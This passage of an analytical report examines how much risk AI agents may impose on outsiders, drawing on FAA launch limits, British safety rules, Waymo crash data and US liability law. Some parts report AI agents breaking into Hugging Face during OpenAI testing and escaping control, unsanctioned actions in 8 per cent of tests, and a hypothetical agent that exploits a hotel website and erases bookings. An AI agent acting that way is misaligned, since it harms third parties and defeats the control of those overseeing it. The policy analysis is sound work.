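Whether AI agents resemble case (b) or case (d) depends on who shares the gains. The first step in Hansson's (2018) *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* is to find out who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it. One person may have several of these roles. *Ethical Risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) applies the roles to AI, using self-driving taxis as an example. Passengers and pedestrians both face some of the risk, but passengers get a ride while pedestrians may get nothing. The company makes the decisions and takes the fare. Douglas and colleagues warn that people who have no say depend on those who decide, and may come to be dominated by them. Paying people after an accident doesn't remove that dependence.

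*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the opinions of 272 experts, who considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI's risks. They assigned the most responsibility for addressing them to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Even with pragmatic safeguards in place, they thought inequality and unemployment from AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results. These are opinions about the future, and they don't measure how much people who never use AI gain from it. But they are a reason not to assume that AI's benefits will reach everyone at risk.

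Case (c) is possible only if the harm can be repaired. A company can restore stolen money, but it can't make people unsee a deepfake or bring back someone who has died. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, the philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that no one could realistically repair. A start-up with $1 million in the bank can't promise to repair $10 million of damage, even if the damage is repairable in principle.

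Victims also have to receive the payment. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, AI developers are generally liable only if they failed to take a well-established precaution and victims can prove it would have prevented the harm. Many outsiders are therefore closer to case (b) than to case (c).

Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't treat the calculation as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. A developer might answer that its AI would save more than 8,000 lives, as ambulances save more people than they kill. The developer would need strong evidence both for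 the number of lives saved and for the one in a million estimate.

The last fact is whether anyone can avoid the exposure. Few outsiders can keep out of an agent's way, since they don't know which agents are running or what those agents will do. Developers and users are better placed to reduce the risk. Hansson compares throwing a brick at someone with throwing a brick off a tall building without checking who is below. The second person doesn't intend any harm, but he could have looked. A developer can check for risks by asking what an agent needs for its job. An agent that compares hotel prices has to read public web pages, but it doesn't need to log in to the hotels' own systems. If users would lose almost nothing without that ability, the developer has no good reason under any of the theories to leave it in.

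## Numerical limits on risk to people who did not choose it

Regulators sometimes set numerical limits on how much danger one party may impose on another. A *risk acceptance criterion* is a rule of this kind, which sets the tolerable level of residual risk before anyone assesses a particular product. Some of these rules are much stricter for people who didn't choose the risk than for people who did. The contrast is especially sharp in American commercial spaceflight, where the law protects passengers very differently from people under the flight path.

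### Rocket passengers and the people below them

A company that sells a seat on a rocket must describe the risks to the passenger in writing, including the safety record of that type of vehicle. Before taking any money, it must also tell the passenger that the US government hasn't certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. The passenger can ask questions and must then consent in writing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses the launches, checks before each one that the company has met these requirements, according to the FAA's *Human Space Flight*.

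The FAA can do little else for the passenger. Since 2004 Congress has barred it from regulating the safety of people on board, with narrow exceptions. Under the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements*, the agency can restrict a design or practice only if it has killed or seriously injured someone on a commercial flight, or contributed to an event that nearly did. The ban expires on 1 January 2028, after which the FAA may propose broader rules. Congress moved the date five times between September 2023 and December 2024 and could easily do so again.

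Passengers get some protection indirectly from rules meant to keep the crew able to steer the rocket away from towns, such as requirements for life support and fire suppression. By May 2025 no passenger and no member of the public had died in a commercial human spaceflight, though a crew member died in a 2014 test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). There have been too few flights to show that the risk is small. The Space Shuttle, a government vehicle, lost its crew on two of its 135 flights, or about one in 68.

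People on the ground sign nothing, so the FAA protects them with numerical limits. The current federal rules, in eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, set two main ones for each launch:

- The expected number of casualties among the public as a whole must not exceed 1 in 10,000.
- The chance that any one member of the public becomes a casualty must not exceed 1 in a million.

A casualty is a death or a serious injury. If a rocket has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and a failure would cause 0.01 casualties on average, the expected number of casualties is 1/100 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is exactly the limit. The same two limits apply separately to each reentry. Judging by the Shuttle's record, its crew faced about 15,000 times the risk allowed for a person on the ground.

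The public needs both limits. If a launch exposed a million people to a 1 in a million risk each, no one's risk would exceed the individual limit, but the expected number of casualties would be one, which is 10,000 times the collective limit. Ex ante contractualism lets people make a harm acceptable by spreading it over more people, and the collective limit prevents this. If a launch put its whole 1 in 10,000 risk on one man living near the pad, it would meet the collective limit, but his risk would be 100 times the individual limit.

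The rules also set separate limits for an intermediate group, people who have to be at or beside the launch site for their jobs but aren't working on that launch. Their individual limit is 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit for everyone else, and their collective limit is twice as high. They haven't agreed to the particular launch, but they know about it and took a job near rockets.

The expected number of casualties doesn't distinguish a small accident from a much rarer disaster. A 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting one person and a 1 in a million chance of hurting 100 people both come to 0.0001. So the FAA adds a rule for rare, severe accidents, which an operator can meet in one of three ways. It can be ready to abort the flight, usually by destroying the rocket or shutting down its engines before it reaches people. It can show that the vehicle is reliable enough. Or it can show that, if a failure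 happened, the expected number of casualties would be no more than 0.001.

### What the limits allow in a year

The FAA sets its limits per launch, so the public's total risk depends on the number of launches. If there were 100 launches a year, all exactly at the limit, the expected number of casualties would be 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 a year, or one death or serious injury per century. Someone exposed to the maximum individual risk from every launch would face a risk of 100 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000, a year. Both figures are upper bounds, because many launches will be below the limit and few people live under every flight path.

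ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026) reports 217 American commercial launches in 2025, which would mean at most one casualty every 46 years or so. The government wants 1,000 launches a year by 2030, which would raise the maximum to one casualty a decade. The transport department also expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035, which would raise it to one a year. That forecast may be far too high, since Walsh's *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* reports an FAA forecast of only 507 operations in 2036. But if it is right, the public's maximum total risk in 2035 will be about 46 times what it was in 2025, even if the limits stay the same.

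An annual limit would prevent this. The FAA suggested one to a committee advising it on the launch rules, according to the FAA's *Launch Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee SpARC450 Recommendation Report*. The industry would have a yearly "budget" of risk, set by comparing its value to the nation with that of other forms of transport, and more capable rockets could use more of it. Some members were intrigued, but the committee didn't agree on any approach.

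The committee instead asked the FAA to consider raising the limits, partly because operators must now fit the risk to ships at sea within limits that used to cover fewer people. It also argued that strict limits on flying over land push launches over the same stretches of ocean, where the risk to ships builds up. These are fair points about where the risk falls. But a per-launch limit already lets total risk rise with the number of launches, so anyone who wants to loosen it should explain what would hold down the total.

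The FAA proposed several changes to its launch rules in late 2026. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes the three from November, which concern how operators guard against severe accidents. None of them would change the limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

### British limits for workers and the public

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggested that a worker's risk of dying from the job should be no higher than 1 in 1,000 a year. It suggested a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the wider good of society. It regarded a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both groups. These figures are guidelines, and most industries keep risks well below the upper limits.

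A risk between the upper limit and 1 in a million is tolerable only if the company has made it "as low as reasonably practicable". It has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant that gives each of them a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying each year. A new valve would halve the risk for 20 years, which would prevent 0.2 deaths on average (1,000 × 1/100,000 × 20). If preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly the figure British officials use, the valve is worth £400,000. The company would have to fit the valve if it cost £300,000, and probably also if it cost £500,000, because that isn't grossly more than the benefit, but not if it cost £50 million.

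In Britain, a company that could cheaply protect its neighbours has to do so even if their risk is already a tenth of the limit. The FAA's two main limits don't include this duty, so a launch operator that meets them doesn't have to spend more to reduce the risk further.

The two countries also differ in how they treat people who choose a risk. The rocket passenger's consent replaces a limit, whereas a British worker who takes a dangerous job is still protected by one, though it is ten times looser than the public's. A limit suits workers because, although they are paid for the risk and can learn about it, their consent is weak if they can't afford to refuse. It would make less sense for a wealthy tourist who could easily stay on the ground.

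The FAA and the HSE set roughly similar limits on risk to people who haven't chosen it. Someone under the flight path of 100 launches a year, each at the FAA's limit, would reach the HSE's limit for the public, although the FAA counts serious injuries as well as deaths. At 1,000 launches a year, that person would reach the HSE's limit for workers.

### Whether people accept more risk when they choose it

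In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr concluded that the public would accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones that offered the same benefit. This is the best-known estimate of the difference.

Starr used accident statistics rather than asking people what risks they accepted. He assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. For each activity, he divided the number of deaths by the hours people spent exposed to it. He estimated the benefit of a voluntary activity, such as skiing or hunting, from what people spent on it, and the benefit of an involuntary one, such as the electricity supply, from what it added to their incomes. When he plotted risk against benefit, the voluntary activities lay far above the involuntary ones, and the gap was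 his factor of 1,000.

An obvious weakness of the method is that people put up with risks they don't accept. A family living beside a smoky power station in the 1950s may have hated the smoke but been unable to stop it or move away. Starr's calculation would count deaths from the smoke as evidence of what society was willing to bear. The result also depended on a few activities and on how he drew lines through the data. When Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed his data in 1975 with other statistical methods, they got quite different results.

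In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns and bicycles. The participants also said how much safer each one would have to be, or how much riskier it could become, for its risk to be just acceptable.

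The respondents considered many existing risks too high, which undermines Starr's assumption that society had already settled on acceptable levels. Their answers supported part of his conclusion, since they would accept more risk from more beneficial activities and had a stricter standard for involuntary ones. But they were also stricter about risks that were unfamiliar, poorly understood or hard to control, and involuntary risks often have these features too. Skiing is voluntary, familiar and partly under the skier's control, while a nuclear plant is none of these to the people living near it. The survey therefore couldn't show how much of the difference was due to choice itself, and 76 members of one civic group aren't a representative sample of the public.

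Starr's finding that people accept more risk when they choose it has held up better than his estimate that they accept about 1,000 times more. An AI developer therefore can't set a limit for outsiders by dividing the risk its users accept by 1,000. But the case for a stricter limit doesn't depend on an exact ratio, since outsiders haven't agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from it.

### What a limit for AI agents would need

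A limit like the FAA's requires a unit of exposure, a harm to count, and a credible estimate of how likely the harm is. All three are harder to supply for an AI agent than for a rocket.

Other industries have natural units for measuring risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that the chance of a failure that prevents an American airliner from landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and that Britain's nuclear industry measures the risk of death per plant-year. For an AI agent, hours or actions taken on other people's systems would be harder to manipulate than the obvious unit, a run, meaning one attempt at a task. A developer could cut each long task into ten short ones, which would make the rate of harm per run about ten times lower without making anyone safer. Runs also vary widely, from booking a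 table to spending three days searching for flaws in software.

Harm from a rocket is easy to define because the FAA counts people who are killed or seriously injured. AI agents have mostly harmed outsiders in other ways, such as breaking into a server or pestering a volunteer. A limit that counted only injuries would miss nearly all of this, and one that counted every unwanted email would be a poor measure of serious harm.

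The launch rules set a separate limit for "critical assets", such as facilities important to national security. The chance that a launch puts one out of action must not exceed 1 in 1,000. A limit for agents could similarly cover the chance of disabling a hospital's records or a payment system. Applying it would also require somebody to notice the harm. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the main databases of AI incidents are voluntary, and OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

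The probability is the hardest part to estimate. The launch rules require an operator's analysis to be statistically valid and its results to match past accidents and tests or be more cautious. AI developers mostly rely on tests of what their models can do, which, as Ziosi and colleagues say, is different from how likely the models are to cause harm.

In some tests, the UK AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions by AI models in about 8 per cent of runs. A rate like this can't be used as the probability of harm in a risk limit. It may be far higher than the rate in ordinary use, because testers choose tasks that are likely to expose problems and sometimes switch off safeguards. It could also be too low, because models in tests may have less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than they will have later. Small changes in the instructions can change the results. The tests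 also count actions, many of which hurt nobody, so multiplying the rate by the number of runs worldwide wouldn't give the number of victims.

Very low rates also take a lot of evidence to establish. An operator that relies on a rocket's reliability to protect the public from severe accidents may have to show a failure rate of about 8 in a million. According to the FAA committee's report, this would take 87,000 flights without a failure, and even that gives only 50 per cent confidence. The reason is that a rocket with exactly that failure rate would have an even chance of getting through them all:

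(1 − 8/1,000,000)^87,000 ≈ 0.5

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than this would take about 375,000 flights without an event, which is three divided by the rate. When the committee reported, the FAA had licensed just over 900 launches.

AI developers are in a much better position than drug developers to show that a risk is below a very low limit. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent harms an outsider in fewer than one run in a million, a developer needs about three million runs without such harm, and large developers can collect that many. But the runs have to resemble real use, and someone has to check each one closely enough to notice any harm. A new version of the model may behave differently, so the count should start again. Developers could meet these conditions sooner for an agent that does one narrow task, such as comparing hotel prices,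 than for one that can do anything its user asks.

When nobody can estimate how often an agent will misbehave, a regulator could copy the FAA's rule for severe accidents and assume that it will. The developer would then have to show how much damage the agent could do with the access it has. An agent that can spend at most $200 and can't log in to other people's systems could lose its user $200, but it would have difficulty disabling a hospital.

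Launch operators reasonably object that even a very reliable spacecraft breaks the original rule by flying over a city, because the calculation ignores how unlikely a failure is. The committee called the calculation "virtually impossible" for vehicles returning to Earth, and one of the FAA's November proposals would relax the requirement for those that fall out of orbit naturally and break up into small pieces. AI developers could similarly complain that any agent with access to email and money looks dangerous if one assumes the worst. That complaint is reasonable for a product that people find useful, but much weaker for an internal test, where the agent rarely needs access to outsiders' systems.

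### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are AI systems for which all three parts exist. The unit is a mile driven. The harm is an injury, which happens in a particular place and usually leaves a record. The cars have now driven enough miles for the injury rate to be meaningful.

Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published crash results for more than 220 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of March 2026. Compared with the crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 84 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 84 per cent fewer that injured motorcyclists. The comparison includes every crash, whoever was at fault, which is the right approach for a limit on imposed risk because an injury is just as harmful when the injured person is blamed for it. Waymo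 reported similar reductions of 92, 82 and 82 per cent in an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, which a scientific journal accepted.

The absolute numbers are small. Waymo calculates that its cars had 47 fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94 per cent, which implies about three such crashes for Waymo and 50 for human drivers. For injuries of any severity, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 707 fewer crashes, a reduction of 82 per cent. That implies about 155 for Waymo, or one every 1.4 million miles. These totals cover injuries to passengers as well as to people outside the car.

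Waymo produced these figures about its own cars, though other researchers have reviewed some of the work and the company must report crashes to federal authorities. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply to snowy country roads.

They also give little evidence about deaths. At average American rates, human drivers kill roughly one pedestrian every 450 million miles, so they would be expected to cause about 0.5 pedestrian deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. Zero deaths or one would be consistent with Waymo's cars being either safer or more dangerous than human drivers. By the rule of three above, showing with 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers would take about 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death. Waymo would need another five years to reach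 that distance at the 4 million miles a week that Alvarez reports.

For injuries, though, a city could already set a limit by requiring that driverless cars injure no more pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, and withdrawing a company's permit if its cars exceed that rate. Human drivers are a good benchmark because pedestrians already face that risk, and a robotaxi often replaces a car that a person would have driven. Ziosi and colleagues warn that some AI developers compare a new model with their own previous model or a competitor's, which can let the total risk rise unnoticed as each model becomes the standard for the next. A benchmark based on human drivers would shift much more slowly. AI agents have no equally good benchmark, because the human assistants they replace would hardly ever break into a stranger's computer while doing a task such as booking a hotel.

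Like a limit per launch, a limit per mile doesn't cap the total risk. If driverless taxis became so cheap that people travelled much more, pedestrians could end up no safer. With 93 per cent fewer pedestrian injury crashes per mile, it would take about 14 times as many miles to cancel the improvement. For cyclists, with 84 per cent fewer, it would take only about six times as many.

A record like Waymo's also takes years to build, and people on the street bear the risk in the meantime. When Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, such cars hadn't driven enough miles for anyone to know how dangerous they were to pedestrians, so a limit based on injury rates couldn't have protected her. Early tests need limits on how the machine operates, such as low speeds, quiet roads and an attentive safety driver, which developers can relax as they record more miles.

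## Compensation and liability for people who did not agree

A patient who takes a drug after fair warning of a harm, and then suffers that harm, usually has no claim against the manufacturer. In American and English law, a medicine isn't defective merely because it is dangerous. A natalizumab patient who develops the brain infection today would bear most of the loss herself, apart from what her insurance pays. This seems tolerable because she knowingly took the risk in the hope of getting better.

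The reasons for leaving a loss with the patient don't apply to an outsider, who got no warning, couldn't refuse, and may have gained nothing. American launch law already treats passengers and outsiders differently. A rocket passenger has to waive any claims against the US government, while the launch operator must have insurance or enough money to cover the largest loss to outsiders that the FAA considers probable, up to $500 million.

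### Warning the patient through the doctor

A drug company can't talk to everyone who takes its medicine, so courts in most American states let the maker of a prescription drug warn the doctor instead. The doctor, whom lawyers call a "learned intermediary", is then responsible for warning the patient. If the company's warning was good enough and the doctor didn't pass it on, the patient has to sue the doctor rather than the company.

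A drug company has to compensate patients who are injured because its warning was inadequate. Diana Levine, an American musician, lost an arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a method that let it reach an artery. The label mentioned the danger but didn't tell doctors to avoid the method. A jury awarded her about $7 million, and in 2009 the Supreme Court upheld the verdict, even though the FDA had approved the label. So a regulator's approval doesn't bar a claim by a patient who didn't know what risk she was accepting.

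A warning can sometimes protect a third party too. In 1977 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer of an oral polio vaccine because it hadn't adequately warned a mother, who then caught polio from her vaccinated baby. With a warning, she could have washed her hands more carefully or been vaccinated herself. But an AI developer doesn't know in advance which websites its agents will disturb. If it warned every business that agents might break in, the businesses would have extra work and no way to refuse the risk.

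### Vaccine injuries

Vaccination protects both the child and the people the child might otherwise have infected. American states require some vaccines before a child can attend school, so the parents' consent isn't entirely free. When a vaccine seriously injures a child, the child has borne a risk partly for the sake of others.

In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove manufacturers out of the market, and doctors feared shortages. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation programme that lets families file claims against the government in a special court without having to prove that anyone was careless. An official table lists the recognised injuries for each vaccine and how soon they should appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. Families with other injuries have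 to prove causation.

The programme pays for medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, a limit that Congress has never raised. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The programme has compensated roughly one person for every million doses, so the tax raises at least $750,000 for each person compensated. In return, manufacturers get considerable protection from lawsuits.

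The law also covers some people who never had the vaccine. Someone who caught polio from a person given the oral vaccine can claim, and the programme pays them on the same terms as a patient.

A fund for AI agents could work similarly. In the invented example of an agent with a million users and 200 serious mistakes a year, a charge of $10 per user would pay every victim in full. But vaccine claims are manageable because doctors record each dose and the list of likely injuries is short. A fund for agents would need equally reliable records of what each agent did. Vaccine makers can also show that nearly everyone benefits from their product, which is one reason to protect them from lawsuits. AI developers would have to show the same before they could fairly ask for that protection.

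### Negligence

Without a compensation fund, an outsider who is harmed has to sue for damages. Suppose a man asks an AI agent to book him a room at a small hotel that turns out to be full. The agent uses a flaw in the hotel's website to cancel another guest's booking and accidentally erases all the rest. The hotel loses $50,000. It could sue the man, the deployer that sold him the agent, or the developer of the underlying model.

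To win a negligence claim, the hotel has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The claim against the man looks weak. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction, and that its user can foresee only some of them. The claim would be stronger if it became widely known that such agents often break into websites.

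According to *Operational Agency* (2026), the user of an autonomous system can defend themselves by pointing to their lawful instructions, and the developer by pointing to the general purpose of its tool. It is also unclear what reasonable care requires when the industry has few settled practices. The hotel may find that everyone involved was about as careful as their competitors. In a New York Times article republished by the Indian Express, Ryan Calo, a law professor who studies autonomous systems, warned of "victims without perpetrators" and said that negligence could be hard to establish when a model does something harmful for the first time.

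This defence gets weaker with every incident. After the attack on Hugging Face, a developer can hardly claim that it never imagined an agent breaking into another company's computers. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic has told prospective investors its models could gain access to third parties' systems against a user's intentions. Legal experts in the New York Times article thought a developer's own tests were among the clearer cases, since no careless customer shares the blame. Hugging Face would therefore probably have a stronger claim than the hotel.

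Even a careless defendant may not have to pay for a purely financial loss. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that the businesses couldn't recover their lost income in negligence, because the leak hadn't injured them or damaged their property. The hotel could argue that its erased records were property. The guest who had to pay more for another room would have a harder time recovering the difference, and many of the losses that agents cause are purely financial, like hers.

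### Product liability

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful and the victim never bought or used the product. In 1969 California's Supreme Court let people sue a carmaker after one of its cars went out of control and hit theirs. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a car or choose another. This reasoning is very close to the argument that outsiders have a stronger claim because they never agreed to the risk.

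The hotel would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss. A design is often defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm. The hotel has a good argument here, since an agent can book rooms without being able to change a hotel's records. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that ordinary product rules are enough when an incident results from flawed design, programming or instructions.

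The claim could fail if the court decides that the agent isn't a product. In 1991 an American appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom guide wasn't strictly liable to two readers who had relied on it and become critically ill, because the ideas in a book are not a product. AI companies can try to argue the same about their systems. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product claim that a bereaved mother had brought against Character.AI, a chatbot company, distinguishing the chatbot's design from the content of its messages. *Operational Agency* suggests that this ruling may not help much with agents, since the case concerned features that made the chatbot seem human. But an agent that deletes bookings does more than produce text, so it resembles a book even less than a chatbot does.

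A bigger difficulty arises when nobody has sold anything, because product liability generally applies to companies that put a product on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack, for example, was for internal research. Open models cause a different problem. Anyone can download and change them, so the developer can blame whoever modified the model.

European law has gone further on software. A revised directive, which EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put into effect, treats software, including AI, as a product and covers the destruction of personal data. But only individuals can claim under it, so a hacked company could not.

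### Abnormally dangerous activities

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. A New York Times editorial, reprinted by DT Next, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who has to pay if the animal bites a neighbour, however well he trained and guarded it. Strict liability also covers some activities, such as storing toxic chemicals. Bryan Choi, a law professor cited in the editorial, notes that lawmakers also applied it to early aviation. Most American states later returned to ordinary negligence for accidents on the ground, as flying became safer and more common.

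Strict liability depends partly on whether the victim chose to be near the danger. Under the rule that American legal scholars recommend to courts, it doesn't cover someone who was hurt while seeking a benefit from a dangerous animal or activity. A visitor who pays to stroke a tiger would have to prove negligence if it hurt them, but a neighbour wouldn't. This is the closest the law comes to distinguishing a patient from a third party.

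Under this rule, the hotel could win without showing that anyone was careless, but it would have to persuade a court that running AI agents is uncommon and creates a high risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The hotel would probably lose, because its loss wasn't physical and millions of people may soon use agents to book hotels. Testing the hacking skills of an agent with reduced safeguards is a better candidate for the rule because few companies do it. Even then, a court would have to extend a rule that courts normally apply to things like explosives, and a legislature could do this more clearly.

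*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that courts should usually look at how the person and the AI system divided the planning, and hold the developer responsible where the system worked like an independent contractor. But it accepts that strict liability serves victims better when no evidence of that division exists. Outsiders are likely to lack this evidence, because the user, the deployer and the developer hold the records.

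Under strict liability, a company whose AI agent saves its users $100 million a year and costs outsiders $10 million can pay for the damage and still have a good business. If a company can't afford to pay for the damage its agent does, the agent may not be worth running. The usual objection to strict liability, that it discourages useful technology, is stronger for products whose benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for them, such as vaccines.

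### California's ban on the autonomy defence

Since January 2026, a Californian statute has barred developers from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI system made the harmful decision by itself. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Maggy Krell, the legislator who proposed it, cited cases of chatbots coaxing children into self-harm.

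The statute is less sweeping than it sounds. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault. California Legislature staff noted in their analysis of the bill that Californians were already responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The new law doesn't replace that standard with strict liability, so the hotel still has to prove its case. A developer may not defend itself by blaming the agent, but it may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and in practice the two arguments could sound similar.

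### The lawsuits and inquiries of 2026

Many of the lawsuits over AI concern harm to users. Florida sued OpenAI in June. Eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT.

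Other claims come from people whom a user allegedly harmed. Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and the widow of one victim says the suspect used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. In November the company asked a federal court to dismiss the claims, arguing that established law doesn't recognise them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

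In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her account the previous June for breaking its rules on violent content but didn't tell the police, which the province says was negligent. OpenAI says the conversations didn't reach its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered most of the conversations to go into the public record, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Her order did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

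Medicine offers a precedent for such claims. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens to kill someone may have a duty to protect the intended victim, who in that case had never been the therapist's patient. But a therapist knows the patient and usually hears a specific threat, whereas a company with hundreds of millions of users must first find the dangerous conversations. The comparison is more convincing in Van Rootselaar's case because OpenAI had noticed the conversations.

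Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff over the agent incidents, indicated that it wouldn't take legal action, and Nvidia has since agreed to buy it. In late September a small nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI, although it said that to its knowledge no AI had hacked the nonprofit itself. It is seeking a court order under California's laws against hacking and unfair competition to stop OpenAI's systems from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

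That same week, it became public that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, was investigating possible harm to consumers, and that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sent OpenAI a subpoena. Bonta sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' experiments.

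OpenAI accepts that its agents broke into Hugging Face but disputes that the lawsuit is fair, saying the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. The complaint alleges more than 80 losses of control over agents during testing, a figure that Bonta's office got from OpenAI itself. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

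The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the two named companies would owe $400,000 in total, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants the profits from the alleged misconduct and an order changing how OpenAI works. These remedies might prevent future harm, but the penalties would go to public funds, not to the organisations that OpenAI's agents entered.

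### The suit to freeze frontier development

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXSI, in San Francisco. The nonprofits want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully (2026).

The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs seek court orders but not damages. It alleges that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community. Much of its evidence is the executives' own statements, such as Dario Amodei's estimate that there is a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly". In the plaintiffs' announcement, reproduced by Orlando Advocate, Phil Aroneanu, one of their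 leaders, wants a freeze until Americans "have a say and a stake" in the technology's future, which is more or less a demand for consent and benefit.

The plaintiffs face several obstacles. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, an argument that California courts have sometimes accepted. They also cite the ban on the autonomy defence to show that developers are responsible for what their systems do, but that statute only removes a defence and doesn't itself make anyone liable. A court deciding a nuisance claim normally weighs the harm against the usefulness of the activity. A judge may be willing to order better containment of tests, but would probably be much more reluctant to stop five companies from improving products that millions of people use.

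Still, the suit asks for the right kind of remedy if its claims about extinction are true, since nobody could collect damages afterwards.

### Harm that nobody sues over

If an AI agent's mistakes cost a million people $10 each, the total loss is $10 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $10. American courts allow one person to sue on behalf of a large group, and outsiders have an advantage over users, who often agree to private arbitration in the terms of service. But somebody still has to discover the loss and find the people affected. The government can penalize a company for small losses to many people without compensating any of them.

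Victims also have to know whom to sue, and victims of misuse often can't tell whose software the culprit used. Courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Some of their daughters developed cancer years later and couldn't tell which of many companies had made their mothers' pills. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let them claim damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. This was reasonably fair because the pills were practically identical. Image generators differ, so the same rule would make a developer that blocks fake nudes pay for harm done with a competitor's software.

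### Losses too large to pay or insure

Compensation also requires a defendant with enough money. According to people who spoke to the Financial Times, OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks in 2025 (summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*). Insurers had refused to provide comprehensive cover, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to pay claims.

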